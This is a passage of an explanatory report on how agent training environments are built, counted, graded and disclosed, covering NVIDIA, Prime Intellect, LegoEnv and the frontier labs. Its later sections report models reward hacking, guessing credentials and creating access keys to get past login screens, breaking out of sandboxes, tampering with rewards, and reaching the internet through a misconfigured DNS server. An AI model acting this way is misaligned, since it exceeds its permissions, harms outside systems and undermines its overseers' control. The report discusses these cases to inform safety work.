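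These results are good evidence that one model can learn much of what several specialists know. They are weaker evidence that dilution had limited the model's performance, because training with the teachers also added new data, some of it from stronger models, and more compute. A fairer test would give the mixed run the same data and compute.

### Five harnesses and two reserved tests

NVIDIA reports that Ultra scored between 65% and 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified with five harnesses: Pi, OpenHands, Hermes, OpenCode and Mini SWE Agent. This 5.4-point range is similar to MiniMax M2.5's 4.1-point range with three harnesses.

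The model had already trained with some of the five harnesses. NVIDIA divided its agent tasks into five groups and trained the model on each with at least two harnesses. The harnesses it used included OpenHands and OpenCode, and Mini SWE Agent produced some of the worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA does not name Pi or Hermes for either stage, although its list also includes unnamed internal harnesses. The model scored at least 65% with all five harnesses, so it did reasonably well with Pi and Hermes too.

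This is fairly good evidence that Ultra can repair code through an unfamiliar harness, but it is little evidence of how well Ultra would use unfamiliar tools. Coding harnesses name and present their functions differently, but nearly all let an agent read files, edit them and run commands. An accounting program has different functions, and an agent's mistakes in it have different consequences.

Two other benchmarks test unfamiliar tasks more directly. NVIDIA held back PinchBench, a set of practical agent tasks, and ProfBench, which covers professional research, until the model was finished, and ran each only once. Ultra scored 90.0 on PinchBench, 1.3 points behind the best of seven open models, and 56.0 on ProfBench, 3.9 points behind the best. NVIDIA gives no scores from before reinforcement learning, so how much the environments contributed to these results is unknown. Version 0.5.0 of NeMo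 Gym later added PinchBench's 147 tasks, so future models trained with the library may have practised on them before being tested.

### Prime Intellect's Environments Hub

Anyone can contribute to Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, whereas NVIDIA decides what goes into its own releases. Prime Intellect opened the hub in August 2025 as an alternative to closed and scattered environments, according to its *Environments Hub* (2025). A contributor packages a set of tasks, a harness and a grader as a Python module. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on one of the company's models, explains that each module has a version number and is separate from the training code. A researcher can therefore change an environment without changing the rest of the system, or test two models on the same version.

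Prime Intellect also pays for contributed environments, offering beginners $100 to $500 each and experienced builders $1,000 to more than $5,000 (*Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program*, 2025). These payments are much smaller than the $20,000 a vendor might charge for a single website replica. A builder who recreates an established benchmark for one of the larger payments must also reproduce its known scores.

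The Hub has grown quickly:

| Date | Environments | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | more than 400 | more than 80 reviewed |
| February 2026 | more than 1,000 | more than 250 creators |
| June 2026 | more than 2,500 | includes cybersecurity and simulated robotics |

The February figures come from Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026), and the June figure comes from its *Post-Training Nemotron 3 on Lab*. The collection also covers software engineering, search, tool use, mathematics and science. Earlier contributions covered browser automation, law and finance.

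The Hub contains both repackaged benchmarks and environments that ask single questions, but there is no published count of either. Prime Intellect pays specifically for copies of popular benchmarks. One of its own environments, math-python, gives the model a Python tool and asks it math questions. One example is to find x if 2⁸ = 4ˣ, which the model could do without the tool. Each environment counts once toward the total, whether it asks questions like this or has an agent spend hours repairing software.

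Simple environments can still produce large gains. In an NVIDIA tutorial, 100 training steps in math-python raised the small Nemotron 3 Nano's score from 21.9% to 90.6% on 32 held-out problems and cost less than $5. With so little training, the model probably learned to use Python correctly and to put its answer in the required format, rather than learning much new mathematics.

On harder tasks, Prime Intellect reports that training in a search environment raised its INTELLECT-3.1 model's BrowseComp score from 7.8% to 14.2%. It also reports that training in a synthetic customer-service environment reliably improves scores on the telephone-company benchmark. It built that environment to closely resemble the benchmark, so the improvement is weak evidence of better customer service in general. Prime Intellect sells training on its platform, so it benefits from good results.

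### What open collections reveal about private ones

Open collections are most likely to resemble private ones in coding, because both draw on public repositories. They are a poorer guide to private collections for office work. NVIDIA runs one of the largest open libraries, yet it used a vendor's tasks to train its teacher model for office work. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym includes desktop software and a browser for operating websites, but its release notes list nothing comparable to the hundreds of website replicas that OpenAI reportedly bought.

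An open collection may also contain fewer useful training environments than its size suggests. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) examined TMax, an open pool of 14,399 terminal environments. A model first removed faulty environments, and the study then kept only those that a capable agent could solve within a fixed budget. About 3,500, or 24%, remained. The other 76% were not all broken, since some of those rejected as too hard might suit a stronger model.

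Some environments also reward agents for cheating. Zarov and colleagues' audit of reward hacking covers leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from the environment, and tasks that gave some reward for repeating the same answer every time. Private environments have faults too, but outsiders cannot measure how common those faults are.

Any laboratory can download the open environments, subject to their licences, and add its own. The open collections therefore indicate a reasonable minimum for the range of tasks available for training, but they do not show how many private environments exist or how good they are.

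## Environments written by language models and tests of transfer

DeepSeek had an agent write the software for its 1,827 general-task environments but did not release them. During 2026 several research groups built similar systems and described them in much more detail. Their papers show how cheaply a model can now write an environment, how often these environments are faulty, and how much training in them improves performance outside them.

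### Agent World Model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Agent World Model in February. It produced 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks, using GPT-5 for each step:

1. **Choose the applications.** The model starts from 100 popular domain names and proposes websites and apps, such as an online shop. Filters keep those that store and change records, and remove near-duplicates.
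2. **Write ten tasks for each.** An agent must be able to do them by calling tools, without clicking on a screen, and the user has already signed in.
3. **Build a database.** The model creates the tables that the tasks need and fills them with invented records.
4. **Write the tools.** An average environment has 35, in about 2,000 lines of Python, and offers them through MCP.
5. **Write a check for each task.** It compares the database before and after the attempt.

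If a piece of code crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to five times.

The process cost about $57 per 100 samples. If each sample is one environment with its ten tasks, all 1,000 environments cost about $570, or about six cents per task. Nebius spent about the same amount on model use for each of its GitHub tasks.

At this price the environments are small and often faulty. The average database holds 129 records. In a search of 100 of the environments, GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs by hand and traced 44% to unusual inputs that the code did not handle. By the two models' counts, bugs made 12–14% of the tasks impossible.

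Because of these faults, GPT-5 sets the reward using both the program's check and the rollout. It awards 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted tool call ends the rollout and gets a reward of −1. In one comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 33.5% on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench after training with this combined grader, and 29.6% after training with the program alone. When a language model graded the rollouts without the program's check, the trained model's score stayed at 26.4%, the same as before training.

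### Building environments from parts

Agent World Model writes each environment from scratch, so fixing an invoice tool in one does nothing for the others. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LegoEnv*, presented a system in November that assembles environments from four kinds of reusable part:

| Part | What it supplies | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Server | an application's tools and database structure | open-source code |
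| Data | the records | public datasets |
| Intent | a change the agent must make, or must not make | published workflow descriptions |
| Rule | a condition the agent has to find and follow | published workflow descriptions |

To make a server, an agent reads an application's code and records its tables, tools and error messages, along with the conditions each tool enforces. A separate program then runs this description, so the server imitates the application's logic but not its screens. The team built 384 working servers from 467 code repositories and used 223 of the servers.

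Only 13–14% of random combinations satisfied all the constraints. A rule about deadlines, for example, needs data with dates. An agent therefore first collected 1,394 workable combinations from automation templates and operating procedures. The system then made 3,400 more by replacing or adding a part.

One combination comes from a US government web page on student privacy. Requests to correct a disputed record go to review, and a denied request must lead to a task offering a hearing, so that nobody closes it silently. The agent works in EspoCRM, a customer-records program, and schedules events in Gladys. It has to read the rule in a notes field, because the request it receives gives only its location. The data also include records that meet all but one part of the rule.

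LegoEnv has 5,465 environments, but Jiang and colleagues count each task as a separate environment. For example, paying a month's approved invoices and chasing overdue invoices in the same applications count as two environments. The figure is therefore comparable with Agent World Model's 10,000 tasks, not its 1,000 environments. LegoEnv's tasks combine more software than Agent World Model's. Nearly all of LegoEnv's successful rollouts use at least two applications, though ten popular applications account for about 60% of all uses.

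### Testing the graders

A builder agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the starting data, the request, a reference solution and the grader, which is a list of about 13 conditions. Positive conditions require a change, such as "invoice 17 is paid", and negative conditions forbid one, such as "invoice 18, which nobody approved, is not paid".

LegoEnv accepts an environment only if it passes five tests. In the table, V⁺ and V⁻ are the positive and negative conditions, V is all of them, W₀ is the starting data, π is the reference solution, and W_π is the data after π runs. a(W) means that condition *a* holds in the data W, and ¬ means "not".

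| Test | Formal statement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, every positive condition fails and every negative one holds | ¬a(W₀) for all a in V⁺; a(W₀) for all a in V⁻ | a reward for doing nothing |
| After the reference solution, every condition holds | a(W_π) for all a in V | a grader that rejects its own solution |
| Each positive condition fails if the agent skips some step *s* | for all a in V⁺ there is an s with ¬a((π∖s)(W₀)) | a requirement that no single step affects |
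| Each negative condition fails for some possible data W′ | for all a in V⁻ there is a W′ with ¬a(W′) | a ban that nothing could break |
| Resetting restores the starting data | reset(W_π) = W₀ | attempts that start from different data |

The first two tests resemble the before-and-after check for coding tasks. The third goes further by leaving out a step of the reference solution. If that solution pays invoice 17 and emails the supplier, skipping the email must make the email condition fail.

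These tests still miss two kinds of fault. One is a condition the builder forgot to include, such as one protecting invoice 18. The other is an unfair requirement in the grader. For example, the grader might require the email's subject to be "Payment confirmed" when neither the request nor the rule mentions a subject. The environment would pass because the reference solution uses those words, but an agent would have to guess them.

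### Repairing unsolvable environments

To find such faults, Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, attempt 4,662 accepted environments eight times each. It solved 71.6% of them at least once. An agent then examined the other 1,324 and sorted them by cause:

- In 52%, the grader demanded something that neither the request nor the rule asked for.
- In 23%, a record, column or tool was missing or inconsistent.
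- The remaining 25% were sound but too hard for the model.

The team repaired the first two groups and did not change the hard tasks. The 997 repairs addressed 33 underlying causes, mostly ambiguous types of condition or unclear instructions to the builder. Correcting the shared part fixes every environment that uses it, including later ones. After the repairs, Qwen3.8-27B solved 777 more environments, which raised the solvable share to 88.3%.

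That figure measures whether tasks are solvable, not whether their graders are accurate, because removing a requirement makes a task easier to pass even if the requirement was fair. The diagnosis is still useful because it shows that three-quarters of the tasks the model never solved were faulty rather than difficult. A laboratory that kept all the unsolved tasks as "hard" would waste compute on the faulty ones.

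### Transfer to harder tasks

After training, an agent may face a harder task in a familiar environment, a familiar kind of job in a new application, tools with unfamiliar names and formats, or a different domain of work. Success with one of these is weak evidence of success with another, and many benchmarks mix them.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied harder tasks and new domains in March. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text-based environments:

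- WebShop, an online shop
- SearchQA, questions to answer with a search engine
- TextCraft, a game of crafting items from Minecraft
- ALFWorld, household chores
- BabyAI, a simple grid world

Each environment's tasks were divided into easy and hard ones according to how well the 7B model did before training. Training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it only slightly more, to 81.4. The transfer was weaker in SearchQA, where training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1 and training on hard tasks raised it to 27.0. Starting with easy tasks and moving on to hard ones usually worked best.

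Task difficulty matters more when the tools are also new. Wang and colleagues tested their 8B model on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The model's score rose by 26.7 points on tasks that need few calls, but only 1.1 points on tasks that need the most.

### Transfer to new applications

LegoEnv's main test is AutomationBench, which has 600 office tasks in 47 simulated commercial applications. None of the 47 are among LegoEnv's 223 applications. The two sets of requests have no sequence of 13 words in common, and the most similar pairs of requests share only a business situation, such as approving invoices.

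| Model | Training in LegoEnv | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | supervised | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | supervised | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 40.3% |

In the supervised runs, the two weaker models learned from Qwen3.8-27B's successful rollouts. The large gains are good evidence that practice in some business applications helps in others, but the two sets of tasks are similar. Both involve several applications and contain misleading records, and 44.5% of AutomationBench's tasks also hide the rule in a record.

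Qwen3.8-27B could not gain much by imitating itself, so the team trained it by reinforcement learning, with the graders providing the reward. The result is much less certain, because the trained model solved 65 tasks that the original had failed but failed 53 that the original had solved, a split that could easily be due to chance. From step 40 onwards, its training reward on LegoEnv kept rising, but its AutomationBench score stayed between 38.3% and 41.3%. Most checkpoints beat the original model, so there was probably a small real gain.

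The run also included 220 repaired tasks that Qwen3.8-27B had never solved in eight attempts. Given 16 more attempts at each task during training, the model solved 48 of them at least once. This supports keeping some tasks with a pass rate of zero in the training mixture.

Jiang and colleagues also compared LegoEnv with other systems. EnvScaler generates environments to fit existing sets of tasks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, describe one that searches for documentation of real online tools and writes working imitations of them. For each system, Qwen3.6-27B learned from 2,229 of Qwen3.8-27B's successful rollouts:

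| Source of the rollouts | Distinct environments | AutomationBench | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| LegoEnv | 1,173 | 29.5% | 72.4% |
| Agent World Model | 556 | 21.5% | 63.8% |
| EnvFactory | 142 | 20.4% | 63.8% |
| EnvScaler | 47 | 16.8% | 61.4% |

Here tasks that share the same starting data count as one environment. All four sources raised the MCP-Mark score by at least 18.9 points, so much of that gain must have come from imitating a stronger model rather than from any particular environments. LegoEnv's lead of 8.6 points is a better measure of what its environments added. That lead could also come from differences in the length and variety of the rollouts, or from chance, since each result comes from a single training run.

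Real data explains only part of LegoEnv's advantage. When the team replaced the public datasets with invented records, the AutomationBench score fell from 30.3% to 28.0%. When it invented the intents instead, the score fell to 27.3%. The team separately compared two samples of equal size, one from before it added rules to every environment and one from after. The later sample led to a score 4 points higher.

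### Transfer to new tools

Agent World Model's developers trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of their environments, because they could not afford to use all 1,000. They then tested the models on three benchmarks with different tools. The 8B model improved on all of them:

- BFCL: 53.8% to 65.9%
- τ²-bench: 26.4% to 33.5%
- MCP-Universe: 6.7% to 11.2%

These gains look less general in an independent test. Xu and colleagues ran the released 8B model on four benchmarks, where it averaged 28.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 29.2%. The 4B model's average rose from 24.1% to 25.5%.

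The difference may come from how the models had to call the tools. Wang and colleagues made them reach every tool through two general functions, one that lists the tools and one that calls them. The untrained 8B model scored about 60% on BFCL's single-turn questions in that set-up, but 84.3% in Xu and colleagues' set-up, where training added just half a point. So part of the original gain probably came from practice with an unfamiliar format.

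EnvScaler's results vary even more between tests. Its 8B model's score on BFCL fell from 53.8% to 36.8% in Wang and colleagues' test, but improved on both parts of BFCL that Xu and colleagues measured. Each of the three groups concluded that its own environments transfer best. A shared test run by an independent group would be more convincing than any of these comparisons.

Training can also make a model worse at recognising when no tool is suitable. Every LegoEnv request requires at least one change, and after supervised training the two weaker models scored 5 to 8 points lower on BFCL's test of whether a model declines unnecessary calls. Agent World Model also never rewards a refusal, and its 8B model scored 5.6 points lower in a similar category. A developer could prevent this by including requests the agent should decline.

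In DeepSeek's experiment, V3.2 also improved on tools absent from training. This is still better evidence of transfer in large models than these tests or NVIDIA's five-harness result.

### Transfer to new domains

Transfer was weakest in Xi and colleagues' tests across their five environments. On average, training raised the 3B and 7B models' scores by 51 and 41 points in the environment they had practised in, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other four. For the 7B model, the changes were:

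| Trained in | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, a stronger result than the averages suggest. After training, the model searched for the key details instead of pasting the whole request into the shop's search bar.

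The worst failure was also in WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's reliance on a list of valid actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop does not. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Skills also transferred poorly to ALFWorld, which responds to every invalid action with only "Nothing happens."

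Training a model in several environments worked much better than relying on transfer between them. A 7B model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 on WebShop and 82.5 on TextCraft, about the same as models trained on each alone. Training in all five environments one after another worked roughly as well as mixing them. Small models can therefore retain several skills at once, but most of those skills have to be trained directly.

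The August study *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* found much stronger transfer. It divided command-line tasks into eight domains and tested an 8B model on about 300 tasks kept out of training. The model solved 32.3% before reinforcement learning and 53.9% after training on all eight domains. Training on debugging and system administration alone produced almost four-fifths of that gain, raising the score to 49.2%. The model trained on these two domains improved in all six others, including data processing, from 29.2% to 47.7%, and numerical work, from 45.5% to 57.6%.

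These domains differ less than a shop and a grid world do, because all the tasks come from one collection and the agent does them all through the same command line. The two studies are compatible if transfer depends more on a shared way of working than on a shared subject.

The terminal study similarly proposes that earlier training supplies individual skills, such as writing a search command, while reinforcement learning teaches the model how to combine them and when to inspect, verify or give up. A statistical model predicting success in the rollouts scored 0.74 when given the agent's behaviour, where 0.5 is chance, but only about 0.55 when given just the skills the agent had used.

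This correlation may not be causal. In one experiment, agents that verified their work succeeded more often, but rewarding verification made agents verify more without raising their scores. Penalising agents for repeating nearly the same command did raise scores.

### Fewer environments with better graders

The terminal study also tested whether quality can make up for quantity by training models on the 3,500 environments left after filtering the TMax collection. For models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the average gain from reinforcement learning was larger with the filtered set than with the full collection, by 106% on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

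The comparison is limited because the scores for the full collection come from its developers' own report, and the new runs changed part of the set-up, such as where the sandboxes ran. The filter also removed both faulty and very hard tasks, so it is unclear which removal helped more. Still, the result agrees with the Arctic-SWE experiment, in which stronger tests improved training on the same coding tasks.

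Wang and colleagues' 4B model became much worse after training in just ten environments, but it improved with 100 and improved further with 526. Xu and colleagues used only 85 environments, with 842 tools, yet their 8B model averaged 33.4%, compared with 32.7% for EnvScaler's model, which used 191 environments. Xu and colleagues' scores rose as they increased the number of environments from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The last increase helped less, but it also added fewer environments.

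The choice of tasks for each training update also matters. In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) filled half of each batch with environments and tasks that the model had seldom practised, and the other half with tasks likely to produce a mixture of successes and failures. An 8B model trained this way for 40 steps on 51 of EnvScaler's environments scored higher than it did at any point in 120 steps of random selection. A laboratory can therefore get more from its existing environments before it generates new ones.

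### From small models to frontier ones

None of these studies trained a closed frontier model, and the few that compared weaker and stronger models mostly found smaller gains for the stronger ones. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write terminal environments based on sources such as Stack Overflow. Training in them raised Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.1% to 10.7%. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 40% to 43%, but the margin of error was 2.5 points, so its gain is uncertain. With EnvSched's task selection, an 8B model gained 9.0 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and a 30B model gained 4.9.

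Weak models still have to learn basic skills, such as formatting a tool call correctly. Strong models already have these skills, so they gain less from training in the same environments. Generated tasks may also be too easy for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, completed 62.6% of Agent World Model's tasks.

SETA's training removed about 8% of Qwen3-8B's failures and 5% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, so the difference between their gains is smaller than it looks in percentage points. A strong model's remaining failures are also usually harder to fix.

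Unlike these research groups, a frontier laboratory can also use a stronger model to write and check the tasks, generate far more rollouts and keep replacing tasks that have become too easy. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to combine skills they already have, a frontier model has more skills to combine. LegoEnv's graders came from a model that scores 32.3% on AutomationBench, lower than the 37.6% scored by the model they were used to train, which may have limited the gain.

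The sizes of the gains are therefore weak evidence about frontier models. So are failures such as relying on BabyAI's list of actions, which affected the two small models differently. Two findings are more likely to apply to frontier models because they depend less on model size. Faulty graders reward the wrong behaviour in any model, and any model gets more relevant practice from environments that resemble its later work.

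## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose about their training environments

DeepSeek and NVIDIA publish at least some totals for their environments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reveal much less about theirs, and they keep their leading models' weights and training data private. The most likely place to find such details is a new model's system card, a long report that mostly covers the model's risks and test results.

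Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, appeared on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared on 9 July. Their sections on training give these details:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of data | public web, public and private datasets, synthetic data from other models | public web, outside partners, users, human trainers and researchers |
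| Reinforcement learning | no mention, only "post-training and fine-tuning" | teaches the model to reason before it answers |
| Number of environments | none given | none given |
| Tasks and tools | none given | none given |

"Private datasets" and data from "partners" could include environments bought from vendors, but neither section makes that connection.

The sections on training are short and change little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long, but its section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found no meaningful differences between the training section for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and earlier versions.

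### Kinds of environment

Anthropic's card is more informative in its alignment chapter, for which Anthropic reviewed training transcripts and looked for behaviour such as cheating and deception. The results mention several kinds of environment. OpenAI named a few kinds of tool in October when it announced a change to its training, described in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The evidence about Google comes from Kourabi and Patel, not from the company.

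| Kind of environment | Company | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding by agents | Anthropic | a comparison of two models in 16 of these environments | disclosure |
| Software operated through its screen | Anthropic | an audit of all such environments | disclosure |
| Mathematics | Anthropic | a published transcript | disclosure |
| Honesty, harmlessness and other alignment goals | Anthropic | separate results in the transcript review | disclosure |
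| Browsers, computer use and code | OpenAI | the October announcement | disclosure |
| Software for biologists | Anthropic | partnership with Benchling | inference |
| Online shops and payments | OpenAI | partnerships with Shopify and Stripe | inference |
| Coding, computer use and machine learning | Google DeepMind | Kourabi and Patel's account of its purchases | outside report |

Job advertisements are weaker evidence than partnerships. For example, xAI's advertisements for "AI tutors" suggest that it employs people to produce training data, but not that these tutors build environments.

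Anthropic has also disclosed some tasks it left out of training. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the company deliberately avoided training that model on cybersecurity tasks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 became much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. That would be impressive transfer, but outsiders cannot judge how impressive without knowing which training tasks were most similar.

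A list of one model's training environments might not match the next model's. Anthropic notes in its study of four security incidents that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 trained on a significantly different mix of environments.

### How well Anthropic knows its own collection

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat, and it then began building tools to monitor reinforcement learning. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic's checks later fell behind.

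In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had learned in environments that did mention one. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and reinstated them only after repairs.

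The freeze did not solve the problem. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use environments rewarded destructive actions. In some tasks, the agent faced a login screen, but the prompt did not include the right username and password. Agents learned to guess common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123", and some created new access keys to get past the screen. The model's knowledge extends to June 2026, so this training probably took place after the freeze.

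Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix. About half either encouraged cheating or made it possible, and the company removed them from future training until it could improve them. Anthropic says it missed the faults because it had tested the environments with weaker models that could not find the ways to cheat, and because it had not rechecked old environments after improving its tests.

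The 10% and 50% figures are not comparable because the first covers all production environments and several kinds of fault, while the second covers only computer use and includes environments where cheating was merely possible. Computer use is also unusually hard to secure. If a builder blocks the command line, an agent may still be able to run code through the browser's developer console.

Anthropic's results for coding look much better. In a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of rollouts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Even a rate that low can affect training. Xiaomi uses roughly 25,000 rollouts in each training step, so a 0.06% rate would produce about 15 rewarded cheats per step. Anthropic's figure also depends on a model recognising the cheating.

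In the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after discovering that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that detects attempts to escape or probe the environment. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused, some pending human review and others pending a better classifier.

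Anthropic also did not know every case in which Claude had internet access. When it looked for further incidents, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, and found no other case as serious.

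These events suggest that Anthropic can list its environments, sort them by type and risk, and switch off selected groups. It knows less about what each environment rewards, and that knowledge can become outdated when a stronger model finds a new way to cheat.

Such mistakes can have serious effects. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real environments that it knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The figure of 80 is one of the few absolute numbers available about the company's collection, but it is only a minimum for the number of flawed environments.

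### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each training or evaluation job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. Many jobs for its upcoming model Astra were still on hold pending stronger security.

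OpenAI may have checked workloads one at a time because it had no central record detailed enough to clear them in groups, or because their security depended on details that differed between jobs. Thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments, according to an anonymous OpenAI security engineer cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). With that many people making changes, an inventory would quickly go out of date. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run with tools.

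On 20 September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. It exploited a misconfigured DNS server, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The model used the connection to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

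OpenAI had already reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet, but had kept some for services that handled measurements, logs and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. A laboratory's published list of the tools in an environment may therefore be incomplete, because an agent may find others that the builder did not know were available.

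### Tools in training and in use

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Agents still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but they search a large stored collection of web pages and practise on simulated online services. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI acknowledges that live access helps teach browsing but considers the risk to outside systems too high until its safeguards improve.

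The finished agent, however, works on the live web. During training, it can practise finding a restaurant's opening hours on a stored page, but not booking a table, because the page cannot accept a booking. OpenAI would need a simulated booking site for that, which could omit obstacles found on real sites, as other replicas do. Stored pages do make training more consistent, because every rollout uses the same prices and search results.

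DeepSeek used live search services for V3.2's search tasks, so two laboratories could both list "web search" as a tool while training their agents under quite different conditions. OpenAI has not published the size of its stored collection or a comparison of agents trained with and without live access, so it is unclear how much browsing skill agents lose by training on the collection instead of the live web.

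Disconnecting everything would be harder still. Some monitoring and testing require outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie. Before the change, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would effectively require research teams to move into them. He also doubted the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

Training also differs from use because a model may suspect that a grader will score its work. In more than half of long coding rollouts at the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader when the prompt had not. The rate was about 5% in alignment environments at the end of training. Most of these mentions did not lead to cheating, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way for users as it does in training environments.

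### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic has not published a specific reason for withholding its inventory of environments. However, when it asked Claude to review a draft of the system card's alignment chapter, it told Claude that it did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not support. The first two reasons probably also apply to environments.

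Competition is probably the stronger reason. Rivals could learn from a list of environments which skills a laboratory considers valuable and which it has neglected. Anthropic already limits Claude's help with building frontier language models because it does not want to speed up certain competitors, according to an earlier system card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Contracts may also restrict disclosure. Anthropic did not describe two of its outside partners' observations in the Fable 5.1 card because it needed permission, and vendors could impose similar terms.

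These are good reasons to keep tasks and graders private, and publishing them would also let future models memorise the answers. They are weaker reasons to withhold broad categories and counts. For example, DeepSeek published a table for V3.2 showing that 59% of its agent tasks involved web search, which would not help anyone copy those tasks.

Counts would also make the laboratories' safety disclosures easier to interpret. When Anthropic reports removing half of its computer-use environments, readers cannot tell whether it removed 20 or 2,000, or whether those environments supplied most of the model's practice with office software or almost none. A useful disclosure would define an environment and give the approximate number of tasks and share of rollouts for each category. Rivals would still learn something about the laboratory's priorities, but publishing only rough ranges a few months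 after release would limit their advantage.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and risk assessment results. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Neither law appears to require a list or count of training environments.

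Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to document how they trained a model and what data they used, but this documentation is mainly for regulators and the businesses that build on the model. The EU's AI Act separately requires a public summary of training content. It is unclear whether that summary would have to describe environments, which are software rather than a fixed set of texts.

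The companies' compliance documents also focus on risk. Anthropic says its framework for the Californian and European rules covers how it assesses and reduces severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the same purpose and has sections on dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company can probably comply with all of these rules without telling the public how many environments it has or what they contain.

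## How the published numbers compare

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish no totals for their environments, so a comparison has to use totals from other developers and research groups. Those totals range from 55 to more than 800,000, mostly because these organizations use "environment" to mean different things.

### One office suite, four counts

Suppose a vendor copies an office suite with three applications (email, a calendar and a spreadsheet) and writes 300 tasks for it, each with its own starting files and grader. The vendor could count this product in four ways:

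| What counts as one environment | Total | Who counts roughly this way |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of work, with all its tasks and a grader | 1 | NVIDIA |
| An application, with its data and tools | 3 | DeepSeek, for V3.2's general tasks |
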